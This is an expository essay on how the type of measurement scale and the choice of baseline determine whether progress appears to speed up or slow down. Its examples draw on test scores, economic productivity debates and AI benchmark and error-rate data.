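# Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down when the measure has no natural scale

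## Kinds of scale and what each lets one say about speed

Progress speeds up when the gain over one period is larger than the gain over the previous period of equal length. People make such claims about school results, national happiness, economies and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). The comparison is easy for a car, because every kilometre is the same length. The points on a test, rating or index are not guaranteed to be equal in this way. A pupil who goes from 40 to 50 on a reading test, and then from 50 to 60, has gained ten points twice, but nobody has shown that the two gains represent the same improvement in reading. If they don't, the pupil's progress may not have been steady, and the marks alone can't show whether it sped up or slowed down.

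Measurement theory, which studies what the numbers on a scale can represent, sorts scales into types. A scale's type determines which statements about speed are meaningful and which only reflect an arbitrary choice of numbers.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, wanted to settle a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured, which a committee of the British Association had debated for seven years without agreeing. He classified scales by how far one can change their numbers and still have the scale serve its purpose. The fewer changes a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry.

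On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values carries information. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Geologists could square every hardness number and lose nothing, since the harder mineral would still have the higher number. The same is true of any strictly increasing change, and from here on "rescaling" means a change of this kind.

An interval scale also has equal units, so equal differences mean equal amounts, but its zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are the standard example. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by a formula of the form x' = ax + b (multiply by 1.8, add 32), and only changes of that form preserve an interval scale. A ratio scale has equal units and a natural zero, which stands for none of the thing measured. Only multiplication by a positive constant preserves it, as in converting inches to feet. Stevens classed periods of time as ratio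 scales and said that absolute temperature probably is one too.

Percentage changes in temperature depend on where the scale puts its zero. If a morning warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature rises by 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and about 3.5% in kelvins, the absolute scale. If the afternoon adds another 5 degrees Celsius, its gain is half the morning's on all three scales, because the position of the zero doesn't affect the comparison of gains.

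Stevens closed with a simple test. If a scale works as well after adding a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still works after squaring or cubing the values, it is not an interval scale either. An examination board that only ranks its candidates could do both to its marks without changing anyone's place.

Length illustrates what a measure needs to show more than order. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, starts by placing rigid rods side by side to see which is longer. He then lays two rods end to end and looks for a third that matches their combined length. This operation lets one assign numbers that add up as the rods do, leaving only the unit to choose. Nobody knows a comparable way to combine two pupils' reading abilities. Stevens thought that people made too much of physical addition and that other operations could establish equal units.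 But some operation is still needed, and for most test scores it is hard to say what it would be.

### What the statisticians objected to

Stevens also used his scale types to decide which statistics are permissible. A mean assumes equal units, so strictly speaking, researchers should not average ordinal scores. He immediately conceded that such averages often led to fruitful results, but textbooks adopted the strict rule. Williams (2021) observes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most students and researchers in psychology still learn Stevens's levels and rules.

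*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), the best-known attack on the rule, is a comic story about a retired professor who sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers are only labels (Stevens's lowest type, the nominal scale), so under the rule averaging them is meaningless. When the freshmen complain that their numbers are too low, a statistician averages them anyway. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. A random draw would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred times. The professor objects, but when he draws about a billion samples of the same size, he finds only two that lie so far out, which supports the statistician's answer even though the rule forbids the calculation.

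Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, turned the joke into a general argument that the type of a scale depends on the question and on what else one knows. At a reception, the hosts handed out raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and number 126 won. A guest who compared her ticket with the winning number used that number as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the same number as a count with a natural zero. One of the two statisticians held number 56 and concluded that he had come too early, which needs only order. They also discussed John Tukey's point that a gauge with small calibration errors does not have exactly equal units, but treating its readings as only a ranking would throw away much of the information they provide.

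In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) point out that the statistician in Lord's story drew a conclusion about the machine, not the football players. The numbers label the players, but their average also indicates how biased the machine is towards low or high values, and they argue that this bias lies on an interval scale. On this reading, the statistician was entitled to use the mean, despite the professor's protest. The reply seems right, and it is consistent with Velleman and Wilkinson's point, since it also makes the scale type depend on what one is asking about.

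A conclusion about size must not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. This principle is narrower than a rule about permissible statistics, but it survives the dispute over such rules and is enough for judging claims about speed. Zand Scholten and Borsboom give the example of a mathematics test that establishes only an order. Boys may outscore girls significantly on the original marks but not on the squared marks, or the other way round, and there is no reason to prefer either set of marks. Velleman and Wilkinson also keep a check of this sort, but they leave it until after the analysis. They advise analysing the data freely, then asking what kind of scale the conclusion needs and whether the data can plausibly supply it.

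A claim of acceleration requires at least an interval scale. The usual practical defence of ordinary statistics, that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales makes little difference for typical data, is weaker here because it was developed for comparisons of group averages. Acceleration is a difference between differences, so unequal units directly distort it.

### Two meanings of acceleration, and a formula

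Absolute acceleration means that the gain per unit of time grows, for example, from 10 points last year to 12 this year. Proportional acceleration means that the percentage gain per unit of time grows, or equivalently that the doubling time shortens. The two often differ. Savings at 5% compound interest accelerate in absolute terms but grow at a constant proportional rate. The series 1, 4, 9, 16 gains 3, then 5, then 7, while its percentage growth falls from 300% to 125% to 78%. For a positive quantity that is growing, proportional acceleration always implies absolute acceleration, but showing that the yearly gains are growing does not show that the doubling time is shortening.

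How much of this survives a change of scale is a matter of school calculus. Let y be the score as a function of time, y' its slope and y'' the rate at which the slope changes, so that absolute acceleration means y'' > 0. Let z = g(y) be the same record after a smooth rescaling with g'(y) > 0. The chain rule gives z' = g'(y)y', and differentiating once more gives

z'' = g'(y)y'' + g''(y)(y')²

The term g'(y)y'' always has the same sign as y'', so only the other term, g''(y)(y')², can turn acceleration into deceleration or the reverse. This term is the bend in the rescaling multiplied by the square of the speed. Because the speed is squared, a modest bend matters a great deal when progress is fast, which is when people most want to know about acceleration.

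On an ordinal scale, g can curve in either direction and as sharply as one likes, so order alone never determines the sign of z'' while the score is changing. An accelerating record becomes a slowing one after rescaling wherever −g''(y)/g'(y) exceeds y''/(y')². Any record that rises throughout even becomes a straight line if each value is replaced with the date on which the record reached it. The pupil's scores of 40, 50 and 60 could be relabelled 40, 42 and 60, which would show progress speeding up, or 40, 58 and 60, which would show it slowing down, without changing their order.

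On an interval scale, the only allowed transformations are g(y) = ay + b with a positive. Since g'' = 0, z'' = ay'', and the acceleration keeps its sign. The ratio of two slopes also stays the same, because both are multiplied by a, so "twice as fast this year as last" is meaningful. Percentage growth becomes ay'/(ay + b), which depends on the arbitrary b. It reduces to y'/y in every unit only on a ratio scale, where b must be zero. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's later table of scale types, which lists percent variation only under ratio scales. Calendar dates are suitable for the horizontal axis because a slope needs only the differences between them, and Stevens classes dates as an interval scale.

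### One machine, three verdicts

Suppose a machine works through a long task with the same chance p of an error at every step. On average, its first error comes at step 1/p. Engineers improve the machine every year, and this average goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Over the same years, the reliability of a single step, 1 − p, goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875.

| Year | Mean steps to an error | Its logarithm (base 2) | Reliability of a step |
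|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 87.5% |

Whether the same machine's progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on which column is used, even though each column can be calculated from any other. Counted in steps, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. The logarithm rises by 1 each year, so progress is steady. Reliability gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, so progress is slowing down.

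The formula explains all of these results. If y grows exponentially at rate k, then y' = ky and y'' = k²y. For the natural logarithm, g'(y) = 1/y and g''(y) = −1/y², so the two terms are k² and −k², which cancel. Reliability, 1 − 1/y, bends more sharply, so its terms are k²/y and −2k²/y, and their sum is negative.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) is a mathematical study of what might happen if AI systems built better AI systems. In it, Ord compares a similar pair of measures, mean time between failures and reliability. If the mean time between failures rises to infinity at some finite date, reliability reaches 100% on that date, and a system that stops making mistakes is not paradoxical. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the thing measured. He finds a milder form of the problem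 in chess, where progress that is roughly linear in Elo ratings is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

A natural zero does not settle which column to believe, since mean steps to an error and reliability both have one. Velleman and Wilkinson cite an old example of the same difficulty, the choice between recording how long a process takes and recording how fast it goes. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes for a form, 50 a year later, and 40 a year after that. The time saved is 10 minutes each year. In forms per hour, the clerk goes from 1 to 1.2 to 1.5, so the yearly gain rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A customer waiting for a single form has reason to count minutes, while a manager with a backlog has reason to count forms per hour. When an interval or ratio scale fixes the sign of acceleration, it does so only for the quantity on that scale, and the choice of that quantity still has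 to be justified.

### Where the zero sits

Percentage growth also depends on where the scale puts zero, a choice that is easy to miss because people rarely plot it. If an index goes from 130 to 140 to 150, the gains are equal and the growth rate falls slightly, from 7.7% to 7.1%. An interval scale allows us to subtract 120 from every value, which gives 10, 20 and 30. The growth rate then falls from 100% to 50%, and the slowdown looks drastic.

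Moving the zero can also reverse the direction of the change in growth rate, though it did not in that example. If the index goes 130, 140, 152, its growth rate rises from 7.7% to 8.6%, which is proportional acceleration. Subtracting 120 gives 10, 20, 32, and the growth rate falls from 100% to 60%, which is proportional deceleration. The absolute acceleration (gains of 10, then 12) is the same in both versions. In general, if c is the value taken as zero, growth accelerates proportionally only when y − c is greater than (y')²/y'', so setting the zero low enough can turn any absolute acceleration into a proportional one.

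The Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's single score for each AI model, is a real example of a measure with values in the low hundreds and a zero set by convention. A percentage increase in such an index has no meaning of its own, and neither does a doubling time.

### From the score to what matters

Every claim about speed based on a test score depends on how the score relates to the trait the test is meant to measure, and on how that trait relates to whatever made people care about it.

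The number of correct answers on the reading test is a ratio scale when used only as a count. Zero means none right, and 20 right answers are twice 10. Stevens called counting the foremost of the ratio scales. As a measure of reading ability, the same count may be only ordinal. A pupil with no correct answers on a hard test may still be able to read a little, and the last ten questions may require far more skill than the first ten, or less. We can therefore be certain that a score is accelerating without knowing whether reading ability is.

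Suppose someone repaired that link and produced a true interval scale of reading ability. The school presumably wants the ability for some purpose, such as enabling its leavers to understand a tenancy agreement. There may be a narrow band of ability below which nobody can do this and above which nearly everybody can. Steady progress in reading would then bring no visible benefit for years, followed by a sudden jump and little afterwards. If w = h(z) is the benefit that ability z brings, the formula applies again, w'' = h'(z)z'' + h''(z)(z')², with a new bend that does not depend on how anyone built the test. This bend can offset the bend from the test or add to it.

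Claims about order require much weaker assumptions about both links than claims about size do. If higher scores tend to go with more ability, and more ability with more of what one wants, a higher score is some evidence of a better result, though not proof. Claims about the size of a gain require each link to be close to a straight line over the whole range in question, or to follow a known curve that one can correct for.

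For AI, both links are in dispute, and Ord treats the disputes separately. First, there is no agreed conception of the intelligence we want to measure. He cites François Chollet's view that intelligence lies in learning new skills efficiently, which would make it capability per unit of input rather than capability itself. Second, even people who agreed on how to rank every AI system would not know what numbers to assign to the ranks, a problem Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed. He illustrates the gap between a measure and intelligence with time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of task they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

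## Deciding what steady progress would look like

Even when a measure is a ratio scale and everyone agrees that it captures what they care about, two people can look at the same record and disagree about whether progress is speeding up. They may have different baselines, meaning different ideas of what steady progress would have looked like. The scale doesn't determine whether steady means equal amounts or equal percentages, or whether to count progress per year or per unit of input, such as money, researchers or computing power.

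Economists have argued about both choices for years. Their dispute is worth studying because the two sides largely accept the same data.

### Counting ideas

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the output of new ideas per researcher, which they call research productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling has continued, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They conclude that research productivity in chips has fallen by that factor, and they report declines in every other area they studied.

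Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from the number of transistors rather than counting them. They assumed that every idea raises the number of transistors by the same percentage. Under that assumption, steady percentage growth means a steady output of ideas, and if 18 times as many people produce the same output, each produces an eighteenth as much.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, repeated the calculation assuming that every idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in research effort gives a 64,197-fold rise in research productivity, where the original calculation found an 18-fold fall from the same data.

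The reversal also happens with less extreme numbers. Guzey and colleagues imagine a wheat field that yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970 and improves by 3% that year. The growth rate falls gradually to 2% by 2010, while the number of wheat researchers stays the same. Research productivity has fallen by a third if progress is measured in percentages, but it has risen by 80% if progress is measured in bushels, because the yearly gain has grown from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4.

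In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They defend a narrower claim, that exponential growth is getting harder because it takes more and more research to sustain. They add that the claim becomes stronger if a field grows by only a constant amount each period while its research effort grows exponentially. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on knowing what an idea is. But it answers a different question from the one in their title, and they had already conceded in the article that a title about exponential growth would in some ways be more accurate.

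Guzey and colleagues have a second complaint, which applies to anyone who picks a baseline after looking at the record. For medical research, Bloom and colleagues switched from percentages to years of life saved, because life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line. For chips they kept percentages, and the number of transistors had risen exponentially. In both cases the baseline matches the historical path, so the output of ideas comes out constant by construction. Research productivity must then fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is advancing. (They did not make the same switch for crop yields, which also rose in a straight line.)

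The count of researchers is uncertain too, but it affects the result much less than the baseline, which reversed the result when changed on its own. When Bloom and colleagues left out research unrelated to semiconductors, the estimated fall in research productivity shrank from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. To turn that fall into a rise, Guzey and colleagues needed three further assumptions, about the spread of semiconductor research into other products, the talent of new recruits and the bureaucracy of ageing firms, and they don't believe the resulting figure.

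A more direct approach is to give ideas a unit. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted patents, using 45 years of records on all US firms. Patents per unit of research spending have increased. A firm's productivity still tends to grow faster when its patents do, but average growth has declined after accounting for patents. They interpret this as a shortfall in growth, not in ideas. Patents can differ enormously in value, so the count also has unequal units, but it at least separates the supply of ideas from the growth that Bloom and colleagues used to infer it.

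### Productivity that rises by equal amounts

The dispute over ideas concerns output per researcher. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, raised the same question about output per year. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), which economists can't observe directly. As The Roots of Progress explains in *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, they take the growth of an economy's output, remove what extra labour and capital account for, and treat what remains as the contribution of technology. In the usual formula,

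Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, α a constant (0.3 in Philippon's main data) and A is TFP.

Textbooks assume that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage. By that standard, American progress has slowed markedly, from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to about 0.5% after 2010 in one widely used series. Philippon argues that progress didn't slow, because TFP was never growing exponentially. It was growing by a constant amount each year, which is a smaller percentage as the level rises. If US TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% of the level at the start, about 1.2% after forty years, when the level had doubled, and about 1% after sixty.

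To test this, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who have US productivity data going back to 1947. George assumes productivity grows by a constant percentage, Daniela assumes it grows by a constant amount, and both extend their fitted trends to 2019. The two trends fit the years before 1983 about equally well. After 1983, Daniela's forecast stays close to the actual figures, while George's climbs far above them, so to him growth appears to have slowed. Philippon then made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, using data from 1890 to 2019. The constant-percentage method's average errors were 30% to 60% larger than those of the constant-amount method, and it did worse in every country.

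Some slowdowns remain on the additive baseline. In units of the American level of 1947, yearly gains in the euro area fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and in Japan from 0.029 to 0.012. Denmark's stayed at 0.026. When yearly gains shrink in amount, they also shrink in percentage terms, so the European and Japanese slowdowns appear on both baselines, while the American one appears only on the percentage baseline. Someone who relied on percentages alone would find a slowdown almost everywhere and miss the difference between Denmark and its neighbours.

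One limit of Philippon's result comes from the scale itself. Economists can write technology as a multiplier on all output, as in the formula above, or on labour alone. The labour multiplier equals A raised to the power 1/(1−α), an exponent of about 1.43. If one multiplier grows by a constant percentage, so does the other, but if the output multiplier rises in a straight line, the labour multiplier curves upwards. Anyone who says that productivity grows by equal amounts therefore has to say which multiplier they mean. Philippon's straight line appears in the output multiplier if one counts better education as part of technology. If one excludes education, the output multiplier may bend slightly downwards, and the labour multiplier is about straight. He finds no clear statistical reason to prefer one description over the other.

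The choice of period also matters, because the progress that looks steady since the Second World War came after a series of sudden accelerations. With American TFP set at 1 in 1890, the yearly gain was 0.017 until about 1933 and 0.057 afterwards, a change that Philippon connects with electrification. He finds similar breaks in Britain around 1650 and 1830.

A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *report likelihood ratios* that Philippon had not reported how much more probable the data were under one model than the other. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) includes a calculation of this kind. It starts with a 90% probability that US growth is exponential and updates it according to how well each model predicted productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 hardly change the probabilities, but later data move them to near certainty for additive growth.

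Jones and colleagues warn that these probabilities are sensitive to the assumed shape of the random errors, and they damped the probabilities for that reason. They also compared only two kinds of growth, and say they could not rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. China's record is ambiguous. In the abstract of a later version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and call the international series "consistent with" the additive model.

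It took so long to tell the models apart because equal amounts and equal percentages look almost the same at first. Let g be the initial growth rate and t the number of years. With the starting level set at 1, the exponential path reaches e^(gt) and the straight line 1 + gt, so the gap between them is roughly (gt)²/2. Jones and colleagues ask when this gap exceeds the noise by some multiple n. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer is about

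t = √(2nσ)/g

For growth of 2% a year, noise of 1% and n = 2, this gives ten years. A quantity growing at 20% a year with the same noise would need one year.

Apart from how well it fits the data, the choice of baseline also implies a view of how growth works. Under exponential growth, each advance makes later advances larger, so an early gain compounds forever. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years sooner. If growth is exponential, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour would be double. If it is additive, TFP would be about 10% higher, which he finds much easier to believe. He gives the example of a microscope that leads to a new molecule and then to better health. The benefit ends there, and there would be reason to expect compounding only if the molecule helped to build better microscopes. A percentage baseline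 is therefore more plausible where improvements feed back into the process that makes them, as when engineers use computers to design the next computers.

### Progress per year and progress per unit of input

Bloom and colleagues measured progress per researcher, while Philippon measured it per year. The same facts can show steady progress when plotted against one and a collapse when plotted against the other. Suppose an AI system's test score rises 10 points each time its developers use ten times as much computing power (compute), and they increase compute tenfold every year.

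| Year | Compute | Score | Points gained | Points per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.0111 |

Progress per year is constant, but the gain per unit of compute falls tenfold each year. Both "AI is hitting diminishing returns" and "AI is improving as fast as ever" could describe this table.

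The yearly gain is the number of points that a tenfold rise in compute brings, multiplied by the number of tenfold rises in a year. If developers only doubled compute every year, the score would gain about 3 points a year instead of 10, even though compute was just as effective. If they increased it a hundredfold, the score would gain 20. A slowdown can therefore come from weaker returns or from slower growth in spending, and you need the record of compute to tell which. The difference matters for a forecast because a company can decide to spend more but can't decide that compute will become more effective.

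Researchers have measured such returns directly by varying the compute used to train AI models on particular tasks and fitting a formula, known as a scaling law, that relates compute to performance. The formula is often a power law, in which each tenfold rise in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. If that percentage is 10 and compute rises tenfold a year, an error of 100 falls to 90, 81 and 72.9 over three years. The error falls by the same percentage each year, but by a smaller amount, and by a far smaller amount per unit of compute. A scaling law alone doesn't show how fast performance improves over time, because it contains no dates.

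Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared AI research with its inputs over several decades. The number of papers and the number of patents each doubled about every ten years, while available compute doubled about every two. Over ten years, compute grew 32-fold and output twofold, so output per unit of compute fell by a factor of 16. Douglas and Verstyuk don't take this as a sign of decay, because they treat research as the joint product of compute and people. They give compute an exponent of 0.2, which they estimate from the share of research organisations' income that isn't spent on pay. Since 32^0.2 = 2, five doublings of compute should double output if the number of researchers stays the same. Output per unit of compute would therefore have fallen even if neither input had become less effective.

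Their measures of AI performance doubled much faster, in 2.5 to 3 years. They consider whether this is because AI has been taking a growing share of the world's compute, since their main estimate holds that share constant. As a rough sign of this growth, the chip maker Nvidia's sales rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Measuring an input badly can make the returns look better or worse than they are.

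### Steady intelligence and accelerating value

Both choices appear in *Three Observations*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025). He states that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, resources that grow by a constant percentage a year produce equal yearly gains in intelligence, as in the table. He also states that the value to society of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

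Together, the two statements allow almost any verdict on progress, depending on the measure. Intelligence grows steadily over time, with sharply diminishing returns to resources, while the value it creates grows at an increasing percentage rate. Altman's wording doesn't settle whether value per unit of resources rises or falls. Let R stand for resources, I for intelligence and V for value, with I = ln R. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, then V = e^(kI) = R^k, where k is the growth rate of value per point of intelligence. Value per unit of resources would fall if k were below 1 and rise if k were above 1. Faster-than-exponential growth means that k rises with intelligence, but k may not yet have passed 1.

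Altman uses "intelligence" as a name for the logarithm of resources, which supplies the equal steps that his claim about value needs. The calculation therefore does not need a separate measure of intelligence, and one could check the combined claim by comparing what developers spend with the value that people get from the results. That value would be hard to measure, but both quantities at least have units.

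### Writing a claim that others can check

A claim about speed needs a measure, a scale, a baseline, a horizontal axis and a period. This template includes all five: "On [measure], which we treat as [an interval or ratio scale], the gain in [amounts or percentages] per [year or unit of input] was [larger or smaller] in [period] than in [earlier period]." On an interval scale, the baseline must be in amounts, not percentages.

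The claim "American productivity growth has slowed" doesn't specify the measure, its scale, the axis, the periods compared, or whether steady progress means equal yearly gains or equal percentage gains. Philippon's figures for US total factor productivity, treated as a ratio scale, show that this last choice can change the answer. From 1947–1990 to 1991–2019, the average gain per year rose from 0.023 to 0.027 of the 1947 level, while the average percentage gain fell from about 1.6% to about 1.1%.

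## Reading percentage scores and error rates

Claims about AI progress often rely on scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to one system after another. The score is the percentage a system gets right. As with the reading test, every point stands for the same number of tasks, but how much ability it represents depends on which tasks the designers chose.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the curve

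Imagine that AI ability rises by the same amount every year. Three teams each write a benchmark of 100 tasks, and a system solves every task at or below its own level. Team A writes most of its tasks for the middle levels, team B for the lowest and team C for the highest.

| Year | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 30 |
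| 4 | 90 | 95 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same steady progress appears to speed up and then slow down on A, slow down throughout on B, and speed up throughout on C, because each year's gain is the number of tasks at the level the systems have just reached. In the rescaling formula given earlier, g is now the share of tasks at or below a given ability, and its bend, g'', is negative wherever the number of tasks falls as difficulty rises.

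Designers can't solve this by spreading their tasks evenly over difficulty, because that would require a scale of difficulty with equal units, which they don't have. A benchmark also isn't much use if all current models get the same score, so designers have a reason to bunch tasks at the difficulties that separate those models. If many tasks are just beyond current models' ability, scores will rise quickly after the benchmark comes out and more slowly later, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

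FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, began with 300 problems that most people would find very hard. A gain of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more of them. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the model may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so one has to look at which problems the model solved. A score of 50% also doesn't mean that we are halfway to automating mathematics.

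Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. One might solve 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much one values the hardest problems.

Scores like these are good enough to rank models roughly and to record when a model first managed a particular task. On their own, they can't support claims that progress is slowing down, that a new model was a major leap, or that AI has covered a given fraction of the distance to human skill. Someone who extends the trend may correctly predict a score of 80% by December without knowing what that score would mean.

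Pooling different kinds of tasks can also produce patterns that none of them shows individually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how a mixture of easy and hard tasks can appear to have a threshold even though scores on each group rise more smoothly. Pooling can also hide changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) notes that as models get larger, their accuracy may dip and then recover on some questions while it rises and then dips on others, so the average seems to stand still.

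### Floors and ceilings

Weak systems that differ in ability can all score at the test's floor, sometimes because the test has too few tasks. Suppose five successive models can solve 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6% of all tasks of some type, each solving four times as many as the last. On a test of 100 such tasks, they will probably score about 0, 0, 2, 6 and 26. (The first model has a 90% chance of scoring zero, and the second a 67% chance.) It then looks as if there was no progress for two generations, followed by rapid progress.

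A system that scores 90% has at most ten points left to gain. Yearly gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink towards zero, whatever happens to the underlying ability. The practical ceiling may also be lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the tasks, a flawless system scores about 94%. A slowdown near the ceiling is therefore not evidence for or against a slowdown in the underlying ability.

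### Charts that end at human level

When a benchmark fills up, researchers move to a harder one, and people who want a longer record put many benchmarks on one chart. A common way to do this is to set each benchmark's first recorded score to −1 and human performance to 0. With s for the first score and h for the human score, a score of y becomes

z = (y − h)/(h − s)

This rescaling is linear, so it preserves the sign of any acceleration within one benchmark. But it makes slopes hard to compare across benchmarks, because it divides each slope by the distance between the first score and the human one. For example, scores on two benchmarks might both rise by 10 points a year, with the first starting 50 points below human level and the second 10 points below. The first line would take five years to reach human level and the second would take one, so the second would look five times as steep.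 The steeper line reflects a later start or a lower human bar, such as casual test-takers instead of specialists.

If a chart includes only benchmarks on which AI has already matched people, the recent lines will be steep even if nothing has sped up. A benchmark released two years ago can be on the chart only if AI matched people on it within two years, while one released ten years ago may have taken nine. A fairer comparison would include benchmarks on which AI still trails people, and measure the share of each year's new benchmarks on which AI reached human level within, say, two years.

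### Accuracy, error rates and nines

If a system's accuracy goes from 90% to 95% to 98%, it gains 5 points and then 3, which is a slowdown. But its error rate goes from 10% to 5% to 2%, so it removes 50% of its errors and then 60% of the rest, which is a speed-up. The conclusions differ because the first compares the points gained at each step, while the second compares the percentage of remaining errors removed.

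Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. An accuracy of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If e is the error rate as a fraction, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/e), which doesn't have to be a whole number. The system above goes from 1 to 1.3 to 1.7 nines, so its first gain is 0.3 and its second is 0.4.

There is a theoretical reason to expect steady progress in nines. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the scaling laws for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word). The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computing power used in training, so L = AC^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants. If an answer needs T tokens and their errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−LT), with e here the base of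 natural logarithms. When errors are rare, the error rate is about LT, and therefore

log(1/error rate) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

If compute grows by a constant percentage a year, the number of nines rises in a straight line while accuracy flattens out. With a commonly used estimate of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

Whether the percentage score or the error rate matters more depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day would find the step from 99% to 99.9% hard to notice, but a bank that processes a million payments would see its mistakes fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Improvement is harder to measure at this level, however. A system that is 99.9% accurate fails about once in a test of 1,000 tasks, so luck or a single mistake in the answer key can decide whether it appears to have improved.

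### From one step to a long task

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, a system completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to the success rate q that one requires, and solving for n, gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − e)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of about 69 steps has a 50% chance of success. At 0.5% that length rises to 138 steps, and at 0.1% to 693. If these were the error rates in three successive years, step accuracy would have risen by 0.5 percentage points and then by 0.4, which looks like a slight slowdown, but the task length would have doubled and then quintupled.

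*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide rapid progress, just as reliability hid the progress of the machine whose mean number of steps to an error doubled every year.

Sinha and colleagues then tested language models on a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect at the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at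 most four sizes per family.

These results contradict the assumption of constant, independent errors. A system that is still right half the time after 15 steps has an average step accuracy of about 95.5%. The models began close to 100%, so their accuracy must have fallen during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to control how many wrong answers it contained. With no mistakes in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, though the largest models showed almost no drop. Adding mistakes to the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even for the largest models, so seeing their own mistakes had made the models more likely to make new ones.

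Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. So a change in training can let a model complete longer tasks without changing its accuracy on a single step, and no formula based on first-step accuracy would predict that.

A further experiment tested how many steps models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A gap of less than 0.2 percentage points between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would then account for an 18-fold difference in length.

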